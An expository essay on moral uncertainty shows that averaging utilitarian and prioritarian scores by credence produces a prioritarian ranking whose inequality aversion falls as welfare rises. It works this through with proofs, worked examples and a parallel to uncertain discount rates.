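# Why averaging over utilitarian and prioritarian views yields another prioritarian rule

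## What do utilitarians, prioritarians and expected choiceworthiness each say?

Utilitarianism and prioritarianism are theories about how to compare outcomes in which different people are well or badly off. Utilitarians hold that equal benefits count equally, whoever receives them, while prioritarians hold that a benefit counts for more the worse off its recipient is. Someone who has followed their debate may well be unsure who is right, or how much extra weight to give benefits to the worse off.

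She still has to make decisions. One proposal is that she should score her options by each view she takes seriously, then average the scores, weighting each view by her confidence in it. If the views are utilitarian and prioritarian, and she can express their scores in common units, the averaged scores rank outcomes as some prioritarian would. We need exact statements of both scoring rules and the averaging rule to see why this result holds and where it fails.

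### Two ways of adding up welfare

Take a fixed population: the same N people exist in every outcome under comparison. Give each person a number w for welfare, meaning how well that person's life goes as a whole. A utilitarian scores an outcome by adding the numbers:

w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N

A prioritarian puts each number through a priority function g before adding:

g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(w_N)

The function g is strictly increasing, so extra welfare for anyone raises the score. It is also strictly concave, so its slope g′(w) falls as welfare w rises. This slope is the marginal moral weight that a prioritarian gives a person at level w, that is, the moral value of a small extra unit of welfare for that person. For a utilitarian, this weight is 1 at every level.

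These are the definitions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025). Economists had worked with prioritarian sums since about 1970, but philosophers mostly came to the idea through Derek Parfit's *Equality or Priority?* (1995), the printed text of his 1991 lecture. Parfit stated the view in words, without a formula: "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are."

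Parfit starts with a case from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. A parent has two children, one healthy and happy, the other with a painful disability. The family could move to a city, where the second child could get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the first child would flourish. Nagel stipulates that the healthy child would gain substantially more from the suburb than the other child would from the city. In Parfit's figures, the city leaves the children at (20, 10) and the suburb leaves them at (25, 9).

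A utilitarian moves to the suburb, 34 against 30. What does a prioritarian do? That depends on g. With g(w) = √w the suburb wins again, 8.00 against 7.63. With g(w) = −1/w the city wins, but barely: −0.150 against −0.151. (Negative scores are harmless, since only the comparison matters.)

In the suburb, the healthy first child gains five units and the second loses one. Under √w, the gain is worth 0.53 and the loss 0.16, so the gain easily outweighs the loss. Under −1/w, which curves more sharply, the gain is worth 0.010 and the loss 0.011, so the loss slightly outweighs a gain five times its size.

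So prioritarianism is a family of views, and knowing that someone is a prioritarian does not tell you where she would move. Parfit acknowledged that prioritarianism, which he called the Priority View, does not fix how much priority the worse off should get. He thought that people must use their judgement to decide when a large benefit to the better off outweighs a small one to the worse off.

### Measuring how much priority

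There is a standard way to put a number on the bend. The degree of inequality aversion at level w is

−w g″(w) / g′(w)

Roughly, it is the percentage by which marginal moral weight falls when a person's welfare rises by one per cent. For a utilitarian it is zero. For a prioritarian it is positive and can vary with the level of welfare.

In one much-used family it takes the same value everywhere. The Atkinson family consists of the functions

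g(w) = w^(1−γ) / (1−γ), with g(w) = ln w when γ = 1

for positive welfare numbers and a constant γ of zero or more. The slope is w^(−γ), and working through the definition above gives a degree of inequality aversion of exactly γ. At γ = 0 the formula is just the utilitarian sum. A handy way to read the parameter is that someone with half your welfare has 2^γ times your marginal moral weight. The square root corresponds to γ = 0.5 (the formula gives 2√w, but doubling every score changes no ranking), and −1/w corresponds to γ = 2. A person at level 10 therefore counts about 1.4 times as much at the margin as a person at level 20 on the first function, and four times as much on the second.

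In Nagel's example, the suburb still scores higher than the city at γ = 1, by 5.42 to 5.30. The verdict changes from the suburb to the city at a γ of about 1.88, and every more inequality-averse member of the Atkinson family also favors the city.

The family comes from the economist Anthony Atkinson's 1970 work on income inequality. According to Adler and Norheim in *Prioritarianism in Practice*, Atkinson wanted a measure of inequality that would stay the same if everyone's income rose in the same proportion, which left only the functions above. Economists later replaced income with welfare. Prioritarians need not use the Atkinson form, though. Adler and Norheim also describe a family named after Serge-Christophe Kolm and Robert Pollak, which uses g(w) = −e^(−βw) with β above zero. Its degree of inequality aversion is βw, which grows as people become better off, so prioritarians who use this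 family cannot describe their inequality aversion with a single number γ.

### Why the welfare numbers must come first

All of this assumes that the w's have a meaning before anyone applies g. When Parfit introduces his figures, he says that each extra unit is a roughly equal benefit, so a person who goes from 99 to 100 gains about as much as one who goes from 9 to 10. The units cannot be dollars, because an extra dollar usually benefits a poor person more than a rich one, and a utilitarian can favour the poor for that reason. The prioritarian claims that welfare itself has, in Parfit's phrase, "diminishing marginal moral importance".

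The philosopher John Broome has questioned whether prioritarianism really differs from utilitarianism. If we define a new welfare measure w* = g(w), the prioritarian's sum of g(w) is the sum of w*, so the prioritarian looks like a utilitarian who measures welfare differently. The algebra is correct, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that w and w* assign different sizes to the same benefits, and that a measure of welfare should be plausible in its own right, not chosen to match a moral ranking.

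Relabelling g(w) as welfare changes Nagel's example. If g(w) = −1/w, the healthy child's gain from the suburb becomes 0.010 and the disabled child's loss becomes 0.011, so the disabled child has more at stake, whereas Nagel stipulated that the healthy child does. This reply requires an independent way of comparing the sizes of benefits to different people, and a reader who doubts that any exists will doubt the distinction. But anyone who is unsure between utilitarianism and prioritarianism has already granted that such a comparison is possible.

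### What the two views share

The utilitarian and prioritarian scoring rules follow from a set of principles. Both views are welfarist, which here means that they meet three conditions. Two outcomes are equally good if each person is equally well off in both. One outcome is better than another if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. Swapping which people have which welfare levels makes no moral difference.

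Prioritarians accept the Pigou-Dalton principle, but utilitarians do not. Under this principle, moving a fixed amount of welfare from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement if it shrinks the gap between them and affects nobody else. In the encyclopedia's example, the first of four people gives three units to the second, which changes the distribution from (10, 2, 25, 5) to (7, 5, 25, 5). A utilitarian is indifferent because both totals are 42. A prioritarian prefers the second outcome, whatever her g, because the three units count for more at a lower level of welfare.

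Utilitarians and prioritarians both accept separability, which requires that the ranking of two outcomes not depend on the welfare of people whom the choice leaves unaffected. Suppose that a choice affects only the first two of four people, and that (6, 6, 4, 4) is better than (11, 3, 4, 4). If the other two people were instead at 90 and 20 in both outcomes, the first outcome would still have to be better, so (6, 6, 90, 20) would beat (11, 3, 90, 20). Parfit draws an analogy with altitude. People high on a mountain find it harder to breathe, but they would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. Similarly, a prioritarian cares about each person's absolute level of welfare, not how it compares with the levels of others. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself will want to reject separability because they think that comparison matters.

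Continuity means that if one outcome is better than another, it stays better after any sufficiently small change in everyone's welfare. This rules out, for example, giving absolute priority to the worst-off person even when her benefit is tiny.

If welfare is measurable, any complete welfarist ranking that satisfies Pigou-Dalton, separability and continuity must be prioritarian, a result that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to the legal scholar Matthew Adler. Without Pigou-Dalton, the ranking must still belong to what Adler and Norheim call the "generalized utilitarian" class, whose members add up some increasing function of each person's welfare. Utilitarianism and every form of prioritarianism belong to this class and differ only in the shape of that function.

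### Averaging over moral views

A person's credence in a moral view is her degree of belief that it is correct, from 0 to 1. Doubt about the weighting function g also counts as moral doubt. In *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, MacAskill and Ord (2018) imagine Tracy, who has 2 per cent credence in utilitarianism and divides the rest evenly among 98 prioritarian views that differ only in the exact shape of g.

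An option's choiceworthiness, on a given view, is how strongly that view favours the option, all things considered. The rule that William MacAskill and Toby Ord defend is to maximize expected choiceworthiness, or MEC for short: choose the option with the highest average choiceworthiness, weighting each view by one's credence in it. For an option A and views 1 to n with credences p₁ to p_n, the quantity to maximize is

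p₁CW₁(A) + p₂CW₂(A) + … + p_nCW_n(A)

The expected choiceworthiness rule can favour an option that no view ranks first. In one of their cases, a doctor, Susan, has a single vial of medicine and two dying patients: Anne, a human, and Charlotte, a chimpanzee. If Anne gets the whole vial, her welfare will be 50 and Charlotte's will be 0. If Charlotte gets it, her welfare will be 100 and Anne's will be 0. If Susan splits it, each patient's welfare will be 49. Susan is sure that welfare simply adds up, but she thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts as much as a human's and that it doesn't count at all. Treating only Anne scores 50 on both views, so its average is 50. Treating only Charlotte scores 100 on the first view and 0 on the second, which also averages 50. Splitting the vial scores 98 on the first and 49 on the second, which averages 73.5. The rule therefore favours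 splitting the vial, which is second best on each view and is intuitively what a careful doctor would do.

The main positive argument for MEC is an analogy with uncertainty about facts, where averaging by probability is the standard method. MacAskill and Ord describe someone who is certain that she must not eat any animal that is a person, but unsure whether chickens are persons. She cannot tell whether her doubt is about the factual question of what chickens can experience or the moral question of what it takes to be a person. If the two kinds of doubt called for different decision rules, she might have good reason to spend a lot of effort finding out which kind she had before deciding whether to eat chicken, which seems bizarre.

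We can assign probabilities to moral claims even if all moral truths are necessary. The thousandth digit of π is necessary too, and a person who hasn't worked it out can still sensibly bet on it at ten to one. I take the argument to support MEC as a default, but it leaves open whether averaging is the right way to handle factual uncertainty.

*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord 2020) restricts MEC to cases that meet two conditions. One is that each view must measure differences in choiceworthiness, so that one gap between options can be, say, three times another. A ranking alone is not enough, because different scores can give the same ranking. Squaring each outcome's total √w score, for instance, would keep the order of outcomes but change how the gaps compare. A prioritarian who uses MEC must therefore treat differences in the sum of g(w) as measuring how much better one outcome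 is than another, which is more than the ranking commits her to.

The other condition is that those differences are comparable across views. It must make sense to say that the gap between two options on one view is some multiple of the gap between two options on the other.

Suppose that Nagel's parent can meet both conditions. She has equal credence in utilitarianism and the prioritarian view with γ = 2. She writes the prioritarian view as g(w) = −400/w, so that a small benefit to someone at level 20 has the same value on both views.

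| Option | Utilitarian value (credence 0.5) | Prioritarian value (credence 0.5) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| City | 30 | −60.00 | −15.00 |
| Suburb | 34 | −60.44 | −13.22 |

If her credence is split evenly between the two views, she should move to the suburb under MEC, because the suburb is better by 4 on the utilitarian view and the city is better by only 0.44 on the prioritarian view. With this conversion between the two scales, her credence in the prioritarian view would have to exceed 0.9 for the city to have the higher expected choiceworthiness.

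## Why is the average of these views itself prioritarian?

Nagel's parent scored the suburb at −13.22 by totaling the two children's values under each view and then averaging the totals. She could have reached the same score by taking half the utilitarian value plus half the prioritarian value for each child and then adding the two results.

| Suburb | First child (welfare 25) | Second child (welfare 9) | Both children |
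|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Half the utilitarian value | 12.50 | 4.50 | 17.00 |
| Half the prioritarian value | −8.00 | −22.22 | −30.22 |
| Sum | 4.50 | −17.72 | −13.22 |

The total is the same either way, but in the bottom row each child's entry depends only on that child's welfare. Both entries come from the same formula, h(w) = 0.5w − 200/w, which rises with w, but more and more slowly, as a priority function must. So although the parent is unsure which view is right, she ranks the two moves exactly as someone certain of prioritarianism would if their priority function were h.

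### The proof for two views

Let p be a person's credence in utilitarianism and 1 − p her credence in a prioritarian view with priority function g, already converted into utilitarian units. If an outcome gives N people the welfare levels w₁ to w_N, its expected choiceworthiness is

p(w₁ + … + w_N) + (1 − p)(g(w₁) + … + g(w_N))

Collecting the terms person by person turns this into

h(w₁) + … + h(w_N), where h(w) = p·w + (1 − p)·g(w)

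Here h is the combined function. The expected choiceworthiness of an outcome is the sum of h over people, so it has the form of a prioritarian score. We still have to show that h is a priority function, meaning that it is strictly increasing and strictly concave.

It is strictly increasing because p·w never falls as w rises, and (1 − p)·g(w) always rises when p is below 1.

For concavity, take two different welfare levels a and b, and a mixture of them, ta + (1 − t)b, with t between 0 and 1. Strict concavity of g means that

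g(ta + (1 − t)b) > t·g(a) + (1 − t)·g(b)

For the utilitarian's straight line, the corresponding two sides are equal. Multiply the inequality by 1 − p, multiply the equality by p, and add them. The result is

h(ta + (1 − t)b) > t·h(a) + (1 − t)·h(b)

which is strict concavity for h. The only step that could go wrong is the multiplication by 1 − p, which preserves the strict inequality as long as 1 − p is positive. So for any credence in utilitarianism short of certainty, the person ranks outcomes as a prioritarian.

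If g is twice differentiable, derivatives give the same answer. The slope of h is p + (1 − p)g′(w), and its second derivative is (1 − p)g″(w). Credence in utilitarianism adds a straight line, which has no curvature, so it reduces the curvature of g but cannot cancel it.

The proof works for any conversion rate between the views, because a positive multiple of g is still strictly concave. A different rate gives a different h, but h is still a priority function. Adding a constant to either view's scores doesn't matter either, since it changes every option's average by the same amount. The person therefore only needs to compare differences in value across the two views, not absolute levels. MacAskill and colleagues call this weaker requirement unit-comparability.

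### A running example

Suppose someone has credence 1/2 in utilitarianism and 1/2 in a prioritarian view with g(w) = 20√w. The slope of g is 10/√w, which equals 1 at a welfare level of 100. Both views therefore give the same moral weight to a small benefit for someone at 100, which makes 100 the reference level. The combined function is h(w) = 0.5w + 10√w, with slope 0.5 + 5/√w.

| Welfare level | Utilitarian weight | Prioritarian weight | Combined weight |
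|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 25 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 400 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The utilitarian gives a small benefit to someone at 25 the same weight as an equal benefit to someone at 100. The prioritarian gives it twice as much weight, and someone who averages the two views gives it 1.5 times as much.

For larger benefits we have to use h itself, because the weights change as welfare changes. Suppose a policy would raise one person from 25 to 36 but lower the welfare of another, who is at 100. A utilitarian would accept a loss of up to 11 units, equal to the gain. The prioritarian would accept up to 19, because a fall from 100 to 81 lowers √w by 1, the same amount that the rise from 25 to 36 raises it. The uncertain person would accept up to about 15.2. At a loss of 15 she supports the policy, although it lowers total welfare by 4.

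### More than two views

The argument does not depend on there being only two views. Suppose that a person has credences p₁ to p_n in views that sum the functions f₁ to f_n, where each function is either an upward-sloping straight line or a priority function. The combined function is then

h(w) = p₁f₁(w) + … + p_nf_n(w)

In the concavity argument, each utilitarian view contributes an equality because its function is a straight line, and each prioritarian view contributes a strict inequality. The credence-weighted average is therefore strictly concave, and so prioritarian, as long as at least one prioritarian view has positive credence. For example, suppose Tracy has 2 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 1 per cent in each of 98 prioritarian views. She can replace all 99 views with the single prioritarian function 0.02w + 0.01(g₁(w) + … + g₉₈(w)).

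Someone might instead spread her credence continuously over degrees of inequality aversion, γ. Her combined function is then the integral of the views' functions over γ, weighted by her credence density. Suppose she spreads her credence evenly over the Atkinson family from γ = 0 to γ = 2, and scales every function to have slope 1 at the reference level of 100. On the view with parameter γ, a small benefit at 25 has 4^γ times the weight of one at 100. Averaged over γ from 0 to 2, this relative weight is about 5.4. Utilitarianism is now a single point on the range and has zero credence, but the proof still holds.

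The integral must be finite, though, and for some reasonable-looking credences it is not. Suppose her credence in γ falls off exponentially, with density e^(−γ), so that her average γ is 1. The weight of a benefit at 25 is then the integral of e^(−γ)·4^γ. Since 4 is greater than e, the weight 4^γ grows faster than the credence shrinks, and the integral is infinite. The same happens at every level up to about 37. If she sets each view's function to zero at 100, every outcome in which anyone is that badly off scores minus infinity, and averaging cannot rank these outcomes. Any finite upper limit on γ avoids the problem.

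### A proof from the principles

We can also prove the result using Adler's theorem that any complete welfarist ranking that satisfies Pigou-Dalton, separability and continuity is prioritarian. We then only need to check that the ranking by averaged scores meets these conditions.

The average is welfarist because both views are. If two outcomes score equally on both views, their average scores are equal, and if one outcome scores higher on both, its average score is higher.

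The average satisfies Pigou-Dalton, the condition that utilitarians reject, as long as the person has any positive credence in prioritarianism. The earlier transfer of three units, which changes (10, 2, 25, 5) into (7, 5, 25, 5), leaves the utilitarian score unchanged. With g(w) = 20√w, it raises the prioritarian score by about 6.1. The average therefore rises by about 6.1 times the person's credence in the prioritarian view. Even if that credence is only one in a thousand, the average rises by about 0.006.

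Separability is harder to show, because averaging the scores behind two separable rankings does not always produce a separable ranking. The average is separable here because both views measure value by a sum over people. When a choice leaves someone unaffected, that person's term is the same in both outcomes, so it cancels from the difference between the outcomes' scores on each view, and therefore on the average. In the running example, moving two people from (6, 6) to (11, 3) adds 2.50 to the combined score, whether the other two are at 4 and 4 or at 90 and 20.

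The average is continuous, meaning that it doesn't jump when welfare changes slightly, because it is a weighted sum of continuous functions. The utilitarian function is a straight line, which has no jumps. The prioritarian function is strictly concave, so it has none either, except possibly at the very bottom of the welfare scale.

### What both proofs assume

Both views must use the same measure of welfare. Suppose instead that the utilitarian view measures welfare by pleasure and the prioritarian view measures it by preference satisfaction. The averaged score is still a sum over people, but each person's term depends on two numbers. If Ann has less pleasure than Ben but more satisfied preferences, we cannot say who is worse off, so we cannot tell which direction of transfer is an improvement under Pigou-Dalton.

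The proofs also assume a fixed population. When every outcome contains the same people, adding a constant to g changes no ranking, but it can change rankings when outcomes contain different numbers of people. The function for Nagel's parent, 0.5w − 200/w, equals zero at w = 20. If she used it to decide whether to have a third child, a child at level 10 would lower the family's score by 15, and a child at level 30 would raise it by 8.33. The threshold of 20 results from writing the prioritarian view as −400/w with no constant added, and nobody chose it as the level at which a new life starts to add value.

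Each view must measure value by a sum over people, not by a curved function of that sum. No view with positive credence may use a convex function of each person's wellbeing, which would give more weight to benefits for the better off.

Finally, the person's credences and the scale between her views must stay the same whatever options she faces. If she instead rescaled the views for each decision, she could make the gap between the best and worst options the same size on both. For Nagel's parent, who has equal credences, this would turn the suburb's lead of 1.78 into a tie. Each of her decisions would still fit some prioritarian rule, but the combined function would change from one decision to the next, so a single prioritarian rule might not fit them all.

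### Who has noticed this?

Writers on moral uncertainty have mostly mentioned this result in passing. In *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill (2019) argued that moral uncertainty has much wider implications for normative ethics than earlier writers had noticed, and he listed egalitarianism among the topics where he believed the implications were new.

In their book, MacAskill and colleagues claim that a morally uncertain person should treat benefits to the badly off as more important than equal benefits to the well off, even if she is fairly confident that the two matter equally. She should have some credence that the worse-off person's benefit matters more, since prioritarians and egalitarians both think so. She should have almost no credence in the opposite view, which they say no reasonable moral position entails. They use the same reasoning to argue for giving some extra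 weight to friends and family, and for giving more weight to relieving suffering than to promoting happiness.

Their claim amounts to the Pigou-Dalton step of the proof from principles. Suppose one person is at 7, another is at 2, and we can give three units to either. Giving the units to the worse-off person leads to (7, 5), and giving them to the better-off person leads to (10, 2). These are the same levels as in the transfer example, so anyone who prefers to benefit the worse-off person also approves of the transfer.

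MacAskill and colleagues do not claim that the uncertain person follows a prioritarian rule. To claim this, they would have to narrow their set of views, because the set includes egalitarianism, and many egalitarians reject separability. Their conclusion is weaker than the theorem but covers more views.

Having "almost no credence" in favouring the better off is also not enough, since even a small credence could outweigh a larger credence in favouring the worse off if the stakes on the unlikely view were high enough. The chapter rules this out by assuming throughout that no view combines such low credence with such high stakes.

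Benefits to the worse off may also be only slightly more important. If the person in the running example raised her credence in utilitarianism to 0.9, a benefit to someone at 25 would count 1.1 times as much as the same benefit to someone at 100. MacAskill and colleagues warn that practical conclusions depend on a person's credences and on how she compares the views.

The same averaging rule can support a different principle when applied to a different set of views. Bukoski (2021), in *Moral Uncertainty and Distributive Sufficiency*, considers someone who divides her credence among libertarianism, egalitarianism and sufficientarianism, the view that everyone should have enough and that inequalities above that threshold do not matter. He argues that maximizing expected choiceworthiness favours a sufficiency principle, which supports redistribution to bring people up to a threshold but not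 to benefit those above it. Libertarians such as Robert Nozick hold that redistributive taxation is wrong even when it meets basic needs. Bukoski thinks the risk of committing that wrong is worth taking when people lack the basics, because failing to help them would be very wrong if justice requires it. The best threshold depends on the person's credences. His conclusion is compatible with the theorem, because Nozick's libertarianism does not rank outcomes by adding up a function of each person's welfare.

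*Expected Value Under Normative Uncertainty*, by Franz Dietrich and Brian Jabarian (2019), comes closest to describing the doubt itself. They write that when a person is unsure among prioritarian valuations that differ only in their degree of prioritarianism, normative uncertainty "boils down to uncertainty about the correct parameter value". This fits someone who is unsure which γ is right. They make the remark while setting up a general framework, and do not ask what kind of rule the average produces. By the theorem, that rule is prioritarian, but it may not belong to the same one-parameter family as the views being averaged.

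## Does uncertainty simply become an intermediate degree of inequality aversion?

Someone with equal credence in utilitarianism (γ = 0) and the square-root prioritarian view (γ = 0.5) is always more averse to inequality than a utilitarian and less averse than the prioritarian. But her degree of inequality aversion changes with people's level of wellbeing, so no single γ describes how she treats everyone. It is 0.45 for people at level 1, 0.25 (halfway between the two views) for people at the reference level of 100, and 0.045 for people at level 10,000.

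### Why the degree changes with welfare

Let f₁ to f_n be the functions that the views in play sum, with credences p₁ to p_n, and let d₁(w) to d_n(w) be the views' own degrees of inequality aversion at level w. The definition of the degree implies that −w·f_i″(w) equals d_i(w)·f_i′(w). The combined function h is a weighted sum, so its slope and second derivative are the same weighted sums of the views' slopes and second derivatives. Putting these into −w·h″(w)/h′(w) gives

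degree of h at w = [p₁f₁′(w)d₁(w) + … + p_nf_n′(w)d_n(w)] / [p₁f₁′(w) + … + p_nf_n′(w)]

At well-being level w, the averaged rule's degree of inequality aversion is a weighted average of the views' degrees. Each view's weight is proportional to the person's credence in it times the marginal moral weight it gives someone at that level. *Generalised Means of Simple Utility Functions with Risk Aversion* (Conniffe 2007) derives the same formula for an investor whose utility of wealth is a weighted sum of simpler utility functions.

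In the running example, the two degrees are 0 and 0.5, and the marginal weights are 1 and 10/√w. The equal credences cancel, so the formula reduces to 5/(√w + 10).

| Welfare level | Prioritarian marginal weight | Prioritarian share of combined weight | Combined degree |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10 | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| 25 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 400 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.045 |

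For someone at level 1, a small benefit is worth ten times as much on the prioritarian view as on the utilitarian one, so the prioritarian view supplies ten elevenths of the combined weight. For someone at level 10,000, it supplies one eleventh. The share changes because the relative stakes on the two views change with the person's level. Her credence in prioritarianism stays at 1/2 throughout, and someone's being badly off is not evidence that prioritarianism is true. The formula therefore doesn't update her credence, although it resembles Bayes' rule with marginal moral weight in place of the likelihood.

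If two views have different degrees of inequality aversion, the formula gives the credence-weighted mean of those degrees only at the reference level, where the two views' marginal weights are equal.

The degree of inequality aversion can vary a lot even within one family. For Nagel's parent, with γ = 2 on her prioritarian view and a reference level of 20, the combined degree at level w is 800/(w² + 400). In the suburb, the degree is 1.66 at the disabled child's level of 9 and 0.78 at the healthy child's level of 25.

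In the running example, a constant γ of 0.25 would always give the worse-off person 4^0.25, or about 1.41, times the marginal weight of someone with four times their welfare.

| Welfare of the two people | Relative weight of the worse off, averaging the views | Relative weight of the worse off, γ = 0.25 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.01 and 0.04 | 1.98 | 1.41 |
| 25 and 100 | 1.50 | 1.41 |
| 10,000 and 40,000 | 1.05 | 1.41 |

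Suppose a policy gives the worse-off person a small benefit and imposes a loss 1.7 times as large on the better-off person. For the pair at the bottom of the welfare scale, she supports the policy, while someone with γ = 0.25 opposes it. For the pair at the top, she opposes the policy even if the loss is only 1.2 times the benefit, while the other person supports it. The two rules agree exactly on trade-offs between people at 50 and 200, because those levels are the same proportional distance below and above the reference level and her credences are equal.

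Multiplying everyone's welfare by the same positive number in every outcome can change the combined rule's ranking, although it leaves the utilitarian ranking and the ranking on any Atkinson view unchanged. The earlier policy raises one person from 25 to 36 and lowers another from 100 to 85. The uncertain person narrowly supports it, because the gain adds 15.5 to her combined score and the loss subtracts 15.3. If all four levels are multiplied by 100, the gain adds 650 and the loss subtracts 828, so she opposes it. Increasing all four levels by about 20 per cent is enough to reverse her verdict.

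This sensitivity to scale follows from weighing the views by what is at stake. Multiplying all welfare by 100 multiplies the utilitarian stakes by 100 but the square-root stakes by only 10. Someone drawn to the Atkinson family because proportional changes don't affect its rankings might still regard this as a defect of averaging.

### How fast does the degree fall?

If every view in play belongs to the Atkinson family, we can calculate the speed of the fall. Write w₀ for the reference level and scale each view to have slope 1 there, so that the view with parameter γ has slope (w/w₀)^(−γ). Let x = ln(w/w₀), which is 0 at the reference level and rises by 0.69 each time welfare doubles. The slope is then e^(−γx), and the combined degree is

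D(x) = q₁γ₁ + … + q_nγ_n, where q_i = p_ie^(−γ_ix) / (p₁e^(−γ₁x) + … + p_ne^(−γ_nx))

The q's are the views' shares of the combined marginal weight. Differentiating q_i with respect to x gives q_i(D − γ_i), so as welfare rises, weight moves from views with above-average γ to views with below-average γ. Multiplying each of these changes by γ_i and adding them up gives the change in the degree:

D′(x) = −[q₁(γ₁ − D)² + … + q_n(γ_n − D)²]

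The expression in brackets is the variance of γ under the weights q, so the degree of inequality aversion falls as log welfare rises, at a rate equal to that variance.

In the running example, each view has a share of one half at level 100, and each view's γ differs from the mean of 0.25 by 0.25, so the variance is 0.0625. Doubling welfare should reduce the degree of inequality aversion by about 0.0625 × 0.69, or 0.043, and it does fall from 0.25 to 0.207. Treating her as having γ = 0.25 is thus a fair approximation within a factor of two of the reference level. It is a poor approximation for Nagel's parent, because her two values of γ are four times as far apart, which makes the variance at the reference level sixteen times as large. Her degree drops from 1.6 to 0.4 between levels 10 and 40.

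The variance is positive unless she is certain of γ, so the degree of inequality aversion always falls as the level rises. For any number of Atkinson views that share a reference level, the combined degree therefore equals the plain credence-weighted mean only at that level.

The same formula implies that, for any two views, the ratio of the more averse view's share to the other's grows without bound as welfare approaches zero, and falls to zero as welfare grows. So with a finite list of views, the combined degree approaches the highest γ on the list for the very badly off and the lowest γ for the very well off. Credences affect the welfare levels at which the change happens, but not these limits.

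So a view she has little confidence in can dominate her judgements about people who are badly off. Suppose she has 99 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 1 per cent in the prioritarian view with γ = 3, with a reference level of 100. At the reference level, her degree of inequality aversion is 0.03. At level 10, a small benefit is worth 1,000 times as much on the prioritarian view as on the utilitarian view, and her degree is 2.7. The prioritarian view supplies more than half of the combined marginal weight for everyone below about level 22. The practical effect depends on how many people are that far below the reference level.

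If she spreads her credence over a continuous range, the formula still holds, with integrals in place of sums. If her credence is spread evenly from γ = 0 to γ = 2, her degree of inequality aversion is about 1.78 at level 1, exactly 1 at the reference level of 100, and about 0.22 at 10,000. If her credence instead falls off as e^(−γ), with no upper limit on γ, there is no most averse view for her to approach, and her degree is 1/(1 + ln(w/100)). This is 1 at level 100, 3.3 at level 50 and 12 at level 40. It goes to infinity as welfare falls towards about 37, where the marginal weight also becomes infinite.

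### The parallel with uncertain discount rates

The same mathematics appears in the economics of discounting. In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, Weitzman (1998) asked how to evaluate projects with effects centuries away, such as measures against climate change, when nobody knows what the return on capital will be by then. At a constant rate r, a dollar that arrives in t years is worth e^(−rt) dollars today, and e^(−rt) is called the discount factor. Weitzman argued that we should average the discount factors across the possible scenarios, not the rates.

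Suppose the discount rate will be either 1 per cent or 5 per cent, with equal probability. A dollar in a hundred years is worth 0.368 dollars today at 1 per cent and 0.007 at 5 per cent, so the average is 0.187. Averaging the rates instead would give 3 per cent and a value of 0.050, little more than a quarter as much.

The average discount factor implies a discount rate at each date. Weitzman showed that this rate is a weighted average of the possible rates, with each rate's weight proportional to its probability times its discount factor. In the example, the implied rate starts at 3 per cent and falls to 1.07 per cent after a century. When the possible rates are constant, the implied rate declines at a speed equal to their weighted variance and approaches the lowest of them. These results are the same as those for γ, with discount rates corresponding to γ, discount factors to marginal moral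 weights, and years from now to log welfare above the reference level. The 5 per cent scenario loses its influence at long horizons because distant dollars are worth almost nothing today there. Similarly, a strongly averse view loses its influence at the top of the welfare scale because it gives benefits there almost no weight.

Weitzman's probabilities concern technology, growth and the state of the environment, not morality. His problem also has only one of the two limits. Every discount factor is 1 at the present, and he considers only later times, whereas people can be either below or above the reference level.

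In *Should we Discount the Far-Distant Future at its Lowest Possible Rate?*, Gollier (2009) objected that Weitzman had arbitrarily assumed that we should invest in any project with a positive expected net present value. If we instead compare projects by their expected value at the future date, we average growth factors e^(rt), and the implied rate rises towards the highest possible rate. For the two scenarios above, the implied average rate over the century is 1.7 per cent if we average present values and 4.3 per cent if we average future values. In *How should the distant future be discounted when discount rates are uncertain?*, Gollier and Weitzman (2010) argued that the puzzle disappears when agents optimize their consumption plans, and that the long-run rate then declines towards its lowest possible value.

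The choice of date matters because it determines when a dollar has the same value in every scenario. Similarly, the reference level in the moral problem is where a benefit has the same value on every view. The economists' solution does not carry over, because a morally uncertain person has no consumption plan from which to work out the right reference level.

### Why not average γ itself?

MEC averages the values that the views assign to an option, as does the standard form of expected value that Dietrich and Jabarian discuss. Someone who thinks of her doubt as uncertainty about γ could average γ instead.

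Raising w/w₀ to the power of minus the mean γ gives the weighted geometric mean of the views' marginal weights, whereas MEC takes their arithmetic mean. An arithmetic mean is never smaller than the corresponding geometric mean, so relative to someone at the reference level, everyone else counts for at least as much under MEC as with the mean γ, including people who are better off. In the running example, someone at level 10,000 has a weight of 0.55 under MEC and 0.32 with the mean γ. Conniffe also found that a geometric mean of power utility functions does keep a constant degree of relative risk aversion.

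Averaging γ has the advantage of not needing a scale for comparing the views. The mean of 0 and 0.5 is 0.25 whatever the reference level is.

But the result depends on which number she uses to describe the views. Instead of γ, she could use the weight each view gives a person with half your welfare relative to you, which is 2^γ. This is 1 for the utilitarian view and 1.41 for the square-root view, and the mean of 1.21 corresponds to a γ of 0.27. For a person with a hundredth of your welfare, the relative weights are 1 and 10, and the mean of 5.5 corresponds to a γ of 0.37. These numbers all describe the same two views, and her credences give her no reason to average one rather than another. Under MEC she averages moral value, so relabelling the views makes no difference, but she has to say how their units compare.

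### A floor under everyone's marginal weight

Any positive credence in utilitarianism also rules out a constant γ for a more basic reason. With credence p in utilitarianism and 1 − p in an Atkinson view with γ above zero, the combined marginal weight is

h′(w) = p + (1 − p)(w/w₀)^(−γ)

The marginal weight under h never falls below p, however well off someone is. On an Atkinson view with γ above zero, marginal weight falls towards zero as welfare grows without limit, so h cannot belong to such a view. It cannot belong to utilitarianism either, the only other member of the family, because utilitarianism gives the same marginal weight at every level of welfare and h does not. Mixing utilitarianism with another Atkinson view therefore never yields an Atkinson view.

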